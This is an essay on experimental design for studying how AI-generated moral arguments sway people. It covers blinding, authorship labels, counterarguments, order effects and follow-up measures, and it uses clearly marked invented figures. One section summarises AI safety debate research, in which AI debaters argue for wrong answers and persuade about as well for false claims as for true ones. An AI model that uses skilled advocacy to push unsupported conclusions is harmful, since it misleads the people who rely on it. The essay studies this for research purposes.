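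That comparison has several problems. ChatGPT's text gave the opposite verdict and reasons for it, so it belongs in the arm with both, and Tamura and colleagues had no other arms to compare it with. Participants answered on a six-point scale without a midpoint, so someone who moved from 3 to 4 counted as having reversed their judgment. Some participants would probably have changed their answers anyway. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* followed people who judged the same dilemmas three times, and found that those who changed their answer between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again. People who said they had thought more about a dilemma or discussed it accounted for only a small proportion of the changes.

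Tamura and colleagues also found that people were more likely to reverse their judgment if they had been less confident in it or had found it difficult, but their general trust in AI made no detectable difference. This could mean that those who changed their minds were glad of a way out of a hard choice, as *Justification optional* proposes. It could equally mean that they were still undecided and listened to a good argument.

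### Giving reasons without giving away the verdict

A reasons-only arm is difficult to build because reasons usually reveal which verdict they support. If an AI writes that broken promises damage trust and that the uncle would be hurt, people can infer that it recommends keeping the promise. They can then defer to that verdict even though the AI never stated it.

This could badly distort the results. Suppose the invented 60% is what the reasons would achieve if nobody guessed the verdict, but 80% of readers do guess it and respond as if the AI had stated it. Endorsement in the reasons-only arm would be

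0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 70% = 68%

The reasons would seem to add 13 points instead of 5, and stating the verdict as well would seem to add only 2. Researchers would conclude that people had weighed the arguments carefully, even though most of the effect came from the verdict.

One solution is to give reasons on both sides. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes an experiment on estimating house prices. Some participants saw an AI's prediction that a price was low, medium or high, along with the evidence for it. Others saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for all three possibilities, also without the prediction. A moral study could similarly list the reasons for keeping the promise and the reasons for breaking it, and show half the participants the AI's verdict as well. Comparing the two halves would cleanly estimate the verdict's effect on people who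 had already seen the main considerations. It would not show how persuasive the AI's one-sided argument is, because nobody would have read that argument without the verdict.

Researchers who want to keep the reasons one-sided can have the AI write reasons for both options, let a computer pick one set at random, and tell participants that they have done so. A reader who sees only reasons for keeping the promise then learns nothing about what the AI would recommend. At the end, researchers should still ask everyone what they think the AI's verdict was. They shouldn't simply drop the people who guessed correctly, because someone persuaded by the reasons may be more likely to assume that the AI agrees. It is safer to compare versions of the text that differ in how often readers guess the verdict.

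Another approach is to give people reasons and leave them to work out the answer. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) asked people which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or protein. In one experiment with 221 people, repeated with 300 more, a simulated AI gave only an explanation, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat, and participants had to decide which meal that favored. They chose better than people without help and did better on a later question that depended on the same fact. In an earlier experiment, people who got both a recommendation and an explanation also made better choices, but they did no better on later questions.

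Gajos and Mamykina think that people read the explanation more carefully when they couldn't just follow a recommendation. They didn't compare the two kinds of help within a single experiment, so differences between the samples may have contributed to the result. But if they are right, the 5 points that reasons add on their own would overstate what they add to an ordinary AI reply, which often includes a recommendation. Researchers should use the 5 points to judge what reasons can do on their own, and the 4 points to judge what they add in normal use.

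Moral studies could also adopt the later question, for example by asking everyone about the bicycle promised to a neighbour, without any AI material. The answers are easier to interpret in a nutrition quiz, because the fact about avocados settles which meal contains more fat. In the moral case, two people can both accept that breaking a promise damages trust and still disagree about whether that outweighs $100.

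## Hiding who wrote the argument

Some people accept an argument because they trust the AI that wrote it, and others reject it because they don't. Researchers can try to remove this effect by blinding, which means not telling people whether an AI or a person wrote the argument. They can also measure the effect with randomized labels, by giving everyone the same text but telling some people that an AI wrote it and others that a person did.

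Neither method removes an AI's skill at persuasive writing. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people in total. Messages from language models changed readers' views even on polarized policies, such as an assault weapons ban.

To measure that skill, researchers also need an argument written by a person, and they have to label both texts both ways. In the invented example, 70% of people endorse the verdict after reading an argument they know an AI wrote. An earlier invented figure was 68% for people who read a human-written argument. The other figures in this table are new and also invented:

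| | AI label | No label | Human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI wrote it | 70% | 71% | 72% |
| A person wrote it | 66% | 67% | 68% |

If every label is true, researchers compare 70% with 68% and conclude that the AI is 2 points more persuasive. With the full table, they can see that the AI's text is 4 points more persuasive than the person's, and that an AI label lowers endorsement by 2 points for either text compared with a human label. Blinding avoids the label's effect, but it can't replace a control group, since 71% of people who read the unlabelled AI text still endorse the verdict.

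According to the review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, Ji and Zhang found that people rated AI-written corrections of misinformation more persuasive than human-written ones, but rated both less persuasive when they carried an AI label. However, how people rate an argument or its author can differ from how much the argument changes their minds.

### The philosopher and the chatbot

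Landes and colleagues found such a difference in their first laptop experiment. GPT-4o wrote advice on six everyday dilemmas, including whether to miss a birthday party for a favourite band's concert. The researchers told some of the 189 participants that the advice came from ChatGPT-4o and the rest that it came from "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable (57.6 out of 100, against 51.1 for the AI). They also rated him as more trustworthy, but only when the advice was altruistic. The researchers found no evidence that he was more persuasive.

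The experiment was too small to show that the two advisers were equally persuasive. Altruistic and egoistic advice led to answers about 13 points apart under one label and 15 points apart under the other. That 2-point difference has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, calculated from the reported test results.

Labels can only show whether people defer to one source more than another. Even a precise result of zero wouldn't rule out deference, because people might defer equally to a philosopher and an AI. In the third laptop experiment, a recommendation swayed people even without reasons.

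In their second experiment, Landes and colleagues varied the adviser's track record instead of its name. The 490 participants judged a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car, then asked two questions of their own to AdviceAI, the chatbot from the third experiment. The researchers had randomly set it to give either useful or useless replies. In one useless reply, a person who asked how to deal with lazy teammates received suggestions about interpretive dance and potted plants. After one more piece of advice of the same quality, all participants read a sensible argument for either the altruistic or the egoistic side of their original dilemma, then judged the dilemma again.

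On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the quality of the useless version at −33.4 and the useful version at 38.0. They still trusted the useless version less after reading the final argument, but its poor record didn't detectably weaken its influence. The opposing arguments moved people about 24 points apart when AdviceAI had been useful and 29 when it had been useless. The 95% interval for this difference runs from 5 points less influence for the useless version to 15 points more, so the poor record probably reduced AdviceAI's influence only slightly, if at all.

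People's rating of the useless version's quality rose from −33.4 to 0.6 after they read one sensible argument, so that argument may have undone much of the damage. They could also have judged the argument on its own merits, or deferred to it because it looked competent.

Egoistic advice changed people's answers by an average of 22.2 points, counting shifts in either direction, compared with 14.8 points for altruistic advice. In the researchers' statistical model, egoistic advice produced a net shift of about 18 points towards the egoistic option, while altruistic advice produced one of 6 to 11 points towards the altruistic option, depending on AdviceAI's record. Egoistic advice had more room to move people if they already leaned towards altruism, as they did in the third experiment.

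### Labels in politics and conspiracy debates

Researchers have run larger label experiments outside morality. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, surveyed 1,601 Americans about little-discussed policies, such as paying college athletes. Everyone read a GPT-4o message in favour of one policy, which the researchers credited to an expert AI model, credited to a human policy expert or left unattributed. Average support rose by 9.74 points out of 100.

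Support rose about 1 point less with the AI label than with the human label. The 95% interval runs from 2.9 points less to 0.8 points more, so the result would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points, the difference the researchers designed the study to detect. The AI label and no label gave almost identical results. But these reactions are from 2024, and both labels claimed expertise, so people might have responded differently to an ordinary chatbot.

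Live conversations gave a similar result in Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*. GPT-4o tried to talk 955 people out of a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief. The researchers told some participants they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Confidence fell by 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs, and the label made no significant difference.

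The researchers never said the expert was human, though. In closing comments, 45% of participants in the expert group wrote as if they had talked to a person, 21% suspected an AI, and the rest wrote too little to tell. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%, compared with 42.7%), but the labels still made no significant difference when the researchers assumed everyone who left had kept their original belief.

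*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design and found a large difference. The researchers recruited people in Britain and the United States who had negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 debate a COVID-19 conspiracy theory with them. Confidence in the theory fell by 7.1 points among people who knew they were talking to an AI, and by 12.9 points among those who believed they were talking to a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker.

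Some of this gap may come from whom the researchers left out. They excluded 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a person, which left 182 in the human-label group. If those 87 hadn't changed their minds at all, the average fall in the whole group would have been

(182 × 12.9 + 87 × 0) / 269 = 8.7 points

That is less than 2 points more than in the AI-label group. If the doubters had responded like the AI-label group, the gap would still be about 4 points. Ballot and colleagues acknowledge that removing the doubters may have left the people who were easiest to persuade.

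They suggest two reasons why their result differs from Boissin and colleagues'. People may pay more attention to the source when the topic is their own health, and they may have become warier of AI since the earlier experiment. Both could apply to a moral question that people care about, so researchers shouldn't assume from the 2024 survey that an AI label makes no difference. The wording of the label can matter too. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people warned about a chatbot's political bias were less likely to describe the chatbot as persuasive.

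### Two older studies of the AI label

Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested the effect of the AI label without using any AI. Participants repeatedly chose which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney, one with a longer life expectancy or one with more dependent children. In the second of three experiments, the researchers first told most participants that an AI had worked out which of these factors mattered more to them, but the researchers had picked the answer at random.

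People who were told that they cared more about life expectancy favoured it in 56% of their choices, compared with 45% in the control group (p = 0.056). In the third experiment, the figures were 45% and 40% (p = 0.15). When the same feedback supposedly came from "expert psychologists", the figure was 60%, significantly higher than in either other group. Feedback about dependants had no clear effect. The evidence that the AI label shifted moral choices is therefore weak, while the evidence for the psychologists' influence is stronger. But only the psychologists were labelled "expert", which could explain the difference.

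Hobbhahn and Landgrebe asked 1,000 Americans about ways of settling moral disagreements, such as democracy and debate, in a future society of exceptionally intelligent and well-educated people. In a second survey, published in 2022 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, they replaced the people with "benevolent AIs", and agreement was much lower.

The human and AI versions appeared in separate surveys rather than being randomly assigned, although respondents to both surveys gave similar answers when only minor wording changed. The versions also differed in more than who made the decisions. In the human version, everyone had become wiser and had their physical needs met, whereas the AI version didn't mention how people were living. Refusing to hand decisions to an AI is also different from rejecting its arguments, since someone could oppose government by AI and still find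 its case for keeping a promise convincing.

### When readers recognize the AI

Blinding fails if people can tell who wrote the text. Headings, bullet points, stock phrases and length can reveal an AI, while a personal anecdote may suggest a human author.

Most readers are bad at using these clues. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments in which 4,600 people identified AI-written self-descriptions with 50% to 52% accuracy, which is close to chance. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news articles from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably distinguish the work of six language models from human writing.

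Some readers may be better at recognizing AI writing than these averages suggest. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* also cites evidence that people who use language models daily for writing recognize AI-written non-fiction with high accuracy. Sehgal and colleagues found that many Prolific workers use ChatGPT daily, though not necessarily for writing, so blinding may fail more often in online experiments.

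Some kinds of text are also easier to recognize. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers correctly identified 154 of 160 human answers and 112 of 160 AI answers. Statistical analysis can pick up clues that most people miss. *How different judgment strategies affect accuracy in generative AI text discrimination* cites research in which it separated AI from human text almost perfectly by style, in English and Japanese.

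Failed blinding matters more when the label has a larger effect. In the invented example, an AI label lowers endorsement by 1 point compared with no label. If 30% of readers recognize the unlabelled AI text and respond as if it had the label, the error is 0.3 points. With a 6-point label effect, the error would be 1.8 points.

Researchers can make the AI's argument harder to recognize by removing headings and lists, matching the AI and human texts in length, and having a person rewrite the AI's argument in ordinary prose. They can also ask the AI for plainer writing, since Xu and Malkin point out that language models can produce less polished and less detailed text that is harder to spot.

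Rewriting can also change how persuasive an argument is. Ballot and colleagues had a second copy of Claude reword the first copy's replies to sound human, and the replies became less polite and less averse to conflict. In a study comparing the writing skills of people and AIs, heavy rewriting would remove part of what the researchers want to measure. A safer method is to have the same editor lightly revise both texts and someone else check that the verdict and reasons are unchanged.

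### Asking people to guess the author

Researchers can test whether blinding worked by asking participants who they think wrote the text. Bang's blinding index, which comes from medical trials, summarizes the guesses in one arm:

blinding index = (correct guesses − wrong guesses) / all participants in the arm

Suppose 100 participants read an unlabelled AI argument. If 50 correctly guess that an AI wrote it, 20 guess a person and 30 are unsure, the index is (50 − 20) / 100 = 0.30. It would be 1 if everyone guessed correctly, −1 if everyone guessed wrongly and 0 if right and wrong guesses were equally common.

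Researchers disagree about how high the index can be before blinding has failed. A report on a chiropractic trial, *Between-group differences in resting-state functional connectivity within the brain's extended triple-network*, generally accepts values up to 0.30. *Does different information disclosure on placebo control affect blinding and trial outcomes?*, a study of acupuncture trials, treats values of 0.2 or more as unblinded. The invented study would pass only by the first standard. In Gallegos and colleagues' no-label group, 31% correctly guessed that the author was an AI and 39% guessed a person, for an index of −0.08.

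An index near zero isn't reassuring if people favour one guess regardless of what they read. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with an acupuncture trial. Of the 44 patients who received real acupuncture, 33 guessed that it was real, but so did 36 of the 45 who received a sham version. Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group and −0.60 for the second, even though the patients' guesses hardly depended on their treatment. Likewise, participants in a study about AI might suspect that an AI wrote everything.

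Petroff and colleagues propose comparing the two groups directly. For a study of AI and human arguments, their index is

P(guess AI | an AI wrote it) − P(guess AI | a person wrote it)

For the acupuncture trial, the equivalent calculation gives 0.75 − 0.80 = −0.05, so blinding worked. For the answers about retinas, it gives 112/160 − 6/160 = 0.66, so readers could often tell the sources apart. Researchers can't calculate this index if every text in the study comes from an AI, as in the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues.

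Petroff and colleagues also recommend removing the "don't know" option, because how often people choose it depends on how staff ask the question. In one of their trials, 29% of patients chose it at one site and 72% at another. But without it, people who dislike guessing may leave the question blank.

It is also hard to choose when to ask participants who wrote the argument. Asking before the moral question draws attention to the source, but if researchers ask afterwards, participants' reactions to the argument may affect their guesses, since someone who disliked it might be quicker to suspect an AI. Researchers can avoid both problems by randomly assigning some extra participants to read the text and guess its author without answering the moral question.

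### Deceiving participants

Researchers can blind a study honestly by telling participants that they won't learn who wrote the text until the end. If researchers randomize the authorship labels, they usually have to lie to some participants. Landes and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed on Prolific to take part in studies involving deception. This is fairer to participants, but people who expect deception may be less likely to believe the label.

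Ballot and colleagues recruited in the same way and instructed Claude to admit that it was an AI if asked. Afterwards, they debriefed participants by telling them the truth, and let them withdraw their data. Gallegos and colleagues also revealed the true author at the end of their survey. Debriefing was especially important in the kidney experiments, because participants could otherwise have left with a false belief about their own values.

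A person who learns that no philosopher wrote the advice may keep the opinion they formed from it, so researchers should also show participants the case for the other side. If they let people withdraw their data, they should report how many did so in each arm. People who changed their minds because of a false label may be more likely to withdraw, which would make the label look less influential than it was.

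Researchers could avoid lying about who wrote the argument by finding a philosopher willing to endorse it. They could then truthfully tell one group that an AI wrote the argument and another that a philosopher endorses it. Saying that a philosopher endorses an argument is a weaker claim than saying that a philosopher wrote it, and the second group still wouldn't know that an AI wrote it until the debriefing.

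## Strong counterarguments and balanced order

An unanswered argument can persuade readers even if they don't know who wrote it. In the invented example, the AI's case raised endorsement from 55% to 70%. Some of that increase may come from good reasons for the verdict, and some from skilled writing that left out awkward facts. Excellent advocacy could therefore bring a weak verdict to the same 70% as a strong verdict that was argued less well.

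In the opposite-verdict design, separate groups each read one side. Researchers can learn more by giving every reader both sides, which tests how much of the AI's case still convinces people once they know the reply. If, in another invented result, 58% endorsed the verdict after reading both sides, then 12 of the 15 points depended on the absence of a reply.

The 58% shows where people end up after reading a case each way. It doesn't measure independent convergence, because these people have still read the AI's argument. It's also only as informative as the counterargument is strong. A weak one would leave endorsement near 70%, and researchers could mistake that for a verdict that withstands criticism.

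### Why a human opponent may be too weak

A counterargument written by a person may be less persuasive than one written by AI. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that even champion debaters were less persuasive than AI. They recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They then tried to persuade British residents of policy positions in live text conversations, while AI models argued for the same positions with other people.

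On a 100-point scale, the debaters moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a non-political topic did. AI moved them another 4.6 points. Randomly chosen laypeople managed only 4.7 points, which left them 8.2 behind the AI. (The AI also raised more money for charity than professional canvassers did.)

The AI and the debaters never argued against each other, so these figures don't predict who would win a direct debate. Still, if a layperson wrote the counterargument and the same gap appeared, the AI's side would have a lead of about 8 points unrelated to the merits of its verdict.

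Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The 43 debaters coached with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. But when Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to human speed and length, the coached debaters tied with it. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how much people changed their views, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

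This suggests that human writers would do better in an experiment with fixed texts. The debaters had to type everything live and couldn't paste in prepared answers, while a philosopher could have a week to write 300 words. The conversations were also about policy, where presenting many facts may be more persuasive than in a dispute about a promise.

### Making the two sides equally strong

The simplest solution is to have the same AI write both arguments, with matching instructions and word limits. This gives both sides an advocate of roughly equal skill. But an AI's training can make it reluctant to defend one verdict, as GPT-5.2 was with conspiracy theories. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) also raises the possibility that language models are more persuasive when arguing for positions they are biased towards. Researchers can reduce this problem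 by having models from several companies each write both sides.

Matching length takes some care in live conversations, because models follow word limits only loosely. Hackenburg and colleagues dealt with this by changing the AI's instructions every day. If E is the target average, p is the share of the planned sample collected so far and M is the average length so far, the remaining messages should aim for

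(E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Suppose the target is 51 words and the first 40% of the sample averages 60. The AI should then aim for an average of (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words for the remaining 60%.

Researchers can also ask experts to rate both arguments and then revise the weaker one. But Stanley and colleagues found in 2018 that people tend to prefer reasons for what they already believe. If most of the experts accept the AI's verdict, they may overrate the case for it and ask for a counterargument that is stronger than it needs to be. To correct for this, researchers can recruit equal numbers of experts from each side and average the two groups' ratings. Even then, the argument that experts rate higher may not be the one that ordinary readers find more persuasive.

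A third method matches the arguments by their measured effect rather than by ratings. Researchers test each argument on a separate group, measure how far it shifts people's views, and edit the texts until both have the same effect. In the invented example, the case for the verdict shifts views by 15 points and the case against it by 20, so the researchers would weaken the case against.

This method measures actual changes of opinion, but, like Ikeda's matching by ratings, it can hide a real difference between the two sides' reasons. Suppose 55% of people endorse the verdict on each of two moral questions without AI. On the first, the reasons are evenly balanced, and equally good advocates can move people 15 points either way. On the second, the reasons for the verdict are much better, so equally good advocates move people 25 points towards it but only 5 points away. To make the second pair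 of arguments equally persuasive, researchers would have to delete the best reasons for the verdict or add rhetoric to the other side. About 55% of people who read both arguments would then probably endorse the verdict on each question, and the study would report a tie on both.

An equalized pair can still be used to test which argument holds up better against the other, since some arguments persuade only people who haven't heard the reply. If two arguments each move people 15 points alone, but 63% endorse the verdict after reading both, the case for the verdict holds up better. This result applies only to those two texts, and one of them may no longer contain its side's best reasons.

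Equalizing the effort put into the arguments is therefore better than equalizing their persuasiveness. Both sides should get the same writers, length, number of drafts and opportunity to answer the other. If one argument is still more persuasive, researchers should report that difference as a finding.

### AI debates with an answer key

In a debate, each side can respond to what the other has said. AI safety researchers have studied debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do, mostly using questions with known answers.

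In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people answered questions about science-fiction stories they hadn't read. Two copies of GPT-4 Turbo with access to the story debated for three rounds, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. They could quote the story, and a program checked that the quotations were genuine. People picked the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 78% after hearing from a single AI that defended the wrong answer half the time. Transcripts in both conditions had the same 900-word limit, so the difference wasn't due to debates giving people more to read.

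The researchers also varied how persuasive the AIs were, this time with other language models as judges. The judges chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive, but less often when a lone adviser was more persuasive. A strong advocate thus seems less dangerous when it faces another strong advocate. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the AI defending the right answer had argued badly.

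Khan and colleagues also needed to separate a debater's skill from the advantage of having the easier side, so they had each pair of debaters swap sides and averaged the results to cancel out that advantage. A moral study can use the same swap to cancel out skill instead. Suppose 66% of readers endorse a verdict when an AI argues for it and a philosopher argues against it, and 50% endorse it when the two swap sides. Support for the verdict with skill cancelled out would be (66 + 50) / 2 = 58%, and the AI's greater skill would add (66 − 50) / 2 = 8 points to whichever side it argues. This calculation assumes that the AI's advantage over the philosopher is the same on both sides.

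Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested AI debate on COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics, who judged whether specific claims about it were true. GPT-4o either debated a copy of itself or acted as a single adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time.

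Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after single advisers. Rahman and colleagues describe this as a 10-point advantage for debate, but that compares only the final scores. Accuracy was already slightly higher before the debates, and the difference in improvement is

(70.1 − 63.2) − (60.0 − 61.4) = 8.3 points

Among sceptics, debate's 4.7-point lead in final accuracy was not statistically significant, and the difference in improvement was only 2 points. But when the single adviser argued against someone's correct first answer, that person kept it only 49% of the time.

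These results may not carry over to moral questions. Without an answer key, researchers can report which side won a moral debate but can't check whether it deserved to win. The advantage of being right may also depend on evidence that people can check. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, an AI defending a wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right. Moral debates may lack a similar safeguard, since quotations can't settle how much weight a moral reason deserves.

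Even on factual questions, AIs in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* argued equally persuasively for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only when people were already confident of the truth. Moral dilemmas are often chosen because people find them hard, so many participants will be unsure, and the more skilled advocate could persuade them whichever side it argues.

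### When two advisers disagree

*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports an experiment from Julius Wolff's doctoral dissertation in which 361 German speakers responded to two life-and-death dilemmas and two everyday ones. Each dilemma came with two short pieces of advice, one labelled as coming from an AI and the other from a person, whose photograph appeared beside it. ChatGPT had written both. The two pieces of advice sometimes agreed and sometimes recommended opposite actions.

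When the advisers agreed, their advice made a large difference. On a 100-point scale, people's answers differed by about 24 points in the life-and-death dilemmas and 26 points in the everyday ones, depending on which action both advisers recommended. When the advisers disagreed, neither label had a clear advantage. Between 44% and 52% of answers favored each adviser, depending on the dilemma, and the rest were at the exact midpoint of the scale.

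A study of moral convergence needs to record which verdict people chose, however that verdict was labelled. In Wolff's experiment, 72% of people who received conflicting advice chose the selfish option in one everyday dilemma, and 27% chose it in the other. Perhaps the selfish argument remained persuasive despite the counterargument in the first dilemma but not in the second. But people may also have held these views before reading the advice, and the experiment had no group without advice for comparison. Without such a group, it also can't support Wolff's conclusion that conflicting advice left the overall pattern of decisions unchanged.

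Wolff also randomized which adviser came first. Position had no significant effect, but the estimates were imprecise. In the life-and-death dilemmas, the odds of following the AI differed between the two positions by a factor of 1.48, with a 95% interval from 0.86 to 2.56. If opinion is evenly split, a factor of 1.48 is a difference of about 10 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 4 points in one direction to 23 in the other. The study could easily have missed an order effect large enough to matter.

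### Which argument comes first

The argument people read first may have an advantage because it shapes how they read the second (a primacy effect), or the second may have an advantage because it is fresher in their minds when they answer (a recency effect). The language models that Tennant and colleagues tested tended to favour the last reason, but people may not. Researchers can't know in advance which effect they will get, so always putting the AI's argument second wouldn't be a safe precaution.

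They can use counterbalancing instead, by randomly assigning half the participants to read the AI's argument first and half to read it second. Suppose that 62% endorse the verdict when the AI's side comes first and 54% when it comes second. In this invented result,

balanced mean = (62 + 54) / 2 = 58%

order effect = 62 − 54 = 8 points

With 1,000 people in each order, the order effect has a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The AI's case is more persuasive when it comes first, which is a primacy effect. Without counterbalancing, researchers would have reported either a 7-point rise from the control group's 55% or a 1-point fall. The balanced mean is 3 points above the control group's, also with a margin of about 4 points, so that difference may be due to chance.

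The balanced mean can also show whether one side's argument loses more of its effect when people read both. Suppose the counterargument is the one from the opposite-verdict arm, which lowered endorsement by 20 points. If both arguments worked as well together as they did separately, endorsement would be 55 + 15 − 20 = 50%. The observed 58% is 8 points higher, with a margin of about 6, so the argument against the verdict lost more of its effect than the argument for it. Less careful reading of two texts wouldn't by itself explain this result, because endorsement would still be only 52.5% if both arguments lost half their effect.

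Researchers also have to decide whether one side gets to respond last. If the second writer has read the first argument, the second argument is better informed as well as later. Khan and colleagues had both debaters write each round at the same time, so each could answer only the other's arguments from earlier rounds. Fixed arguments can follow the same format, with two openings written independently and then two replies.

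### What averaging cannot remove

Averaging the two orders removes the effect of position only if both arguments gain equally from going first. Let m be endorsement when neither side benefits from its position, *a* the number of points the AI's case gains by going first, and *b* the number the counterargument gains by going first. Then

AI first: m + a = 62

AI second: m − b = 54

balanced mean = m + (a − b) / 2 = 58

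If both arguments gain 4 points, m is 58%. If the AI's case gains 8 and the counterargument gains nothing, m is 54%, slightly below the control group. If only the counterargument gains, m is 62%. All three produce the same two observed percentages. The gains could be unequal if one argument opens with a vivid story that affects how people read everything after it, while the other is a list of considerations that works equally well in either position.

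An average can also hide how unstable people's opinions are. In the invented result, at least 8% of people would change their answer if they read the arguments in the other order. Results of 90% and 26% would also average 58%, but they would suggest that most people had no settled view. Researchers should report the result for each order alongside the average.

Changing the order also can't fix flaws in the arguments. If both writers miss that the uncle has already sold his old laptop, readers may miss it too. An AI that writes both sides is especially likely to leave the same gap in each.

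### Philosophers and the order of cases

Experiments with several dilemmas also need to balance the order of the dilemmas, because one case can affect how people judge the next. People tend to find it less acceptable to divert a runaway trolley if they have just considered pushing a stranger in front of it.

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) found that changing the order of moral scenarios affected professional philosophers about as much as other academics and people outside universities, even though philosophers know these cases well and have thought about the principles behind them. The scenarios tested whether people judge harming someone as a means to be worse than harming them as a side effect, whether they judge acting to be worse than failing to act, and whether they blame a person more for bad luck. The order also affected which general principles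 the philosophers endorsed afterwards, so some of them may have been fitting their principles to the answers they had just given.

Encouraging philosophers to stop and think didn't reduce the order effects in a later experiment. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise, and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) made some participants wait and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it. Philosophers were no less susceptible to order effects than academics from other fields. Wording also influenced their answers to a version of the "Asian disease" problem, which describes the same outcomes in terms of either lives saved or lives lost.

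These results suggest that neither using experts nor having participants pause to reflect will reliably remove order effects from a moral study. But the results concern the order of cases, and don't show that philosophers are equally sensitive to the order of two opposing arguments about a single case.

Four dilemmas can be arranged in 24 orders, but researchers need only four of them for a balanced design. Across the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, each dilemma appears once in every position and directly follows each of the others once. Researchers can also analyse only the first dilemma each person judged, since no earlier dilemma could have affected that answer, but this discards three-quarters of the data. They can't do the same with a pair of arguments, because people who answer after the first argument have heard only one side.

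## Asking again after a delay

Even in a well-balanced study, people usually answer within minutes of reading the argument. Some may go along with the AI in the moment, or repeat a phrase they have just read. Researchers can check for this by asking the same people the same question weeks or months later, without showing them the argument again.

If the AI's influence is still measurable after the delay, momentary compliance and memory of the wording are unlikely to explain all of it. But a delay can't show why an opinion lasted, so a lasting opinion may still be the result of persuasion rather than independent convergence. Someone who deferred to the AI in March may still hold its verdict in May, having forgotten where it came from. Lasting influence also doesn't favour one verdict over another, since Lyu and colleagues found that chatbots with opposite moral principles both produced shifts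 that were still there two weeks later.

### The persistence ratio

The persistence ratio is the share of the AI's immediate effect that remains at the follow-up:

persistence ratio = later effect / immediate effect

Researchers measure each effect against the control group's answers at the same point in time. In the invented example, the immediate effect is 70 − 55 = 15 points. Suppose that six weeks later 66% of the AI arm and 57% of the control group endorse the verdict. The later effect is 66 − 57 = 9 points, and its ratio to the immediate effect is 9/15 = 0.6.

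The control group's second answer matters because opinions can drift without the AI. A researcher who instead compared the later 66% with the original 55% would get 11/15, or 0.73. Teng and colleagues' two-week follow-up lacked a comparison with a control group's second answer.

With 1,000 people in each arm answering both times, a ratio of 0.6 between the delayed and immediate effects has a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 0.2 to 0.3, depending on how closely people's two answers match. If the immediate effect is small, the ratio can be almost meaningless, because a slight change in that effect changes the ratio enormously. Researchers should therefore report both effects as well as the ratio. Some people may have gone back to their old view while others adopted the AI's view only later, so a ratio of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of the people the AI persuaded stayed persuaded.

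### How much influence is left

Researchers measured lasting persuasion before chatbots were common. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) randomly assigned 3,571 Mechanical Turk workers to read nothing or one of five published opinion pieces, on subjects such as climate, veterans and a flat tax. Reading a piece moved opinions on its subject by 10 to 20 percentage points and had essentially no effect on opinions about the other subjects. According to *Study shows newspaper op-eds change minds* (2018), a Yale University news release, the gap in opinion between readers and the control group halved within 10 days but then changed little up to day 30.

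In the best-known AI experiment, the change in belief did not fade. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo argue with Americans about a conspiracy theory they believed. A control group talked to the AI about something unrelated. Belief in the theory fell by about 20%. In the first of their two experiments, the researchers asked again after 10 days and after two months. In a popular article published in Slovene, *Kako razbiti teorije zarote*, they report that doubt was the same after two months as right after the conversation, which averaged 8.4 minutes. That implies a persistence ratio close to 1.

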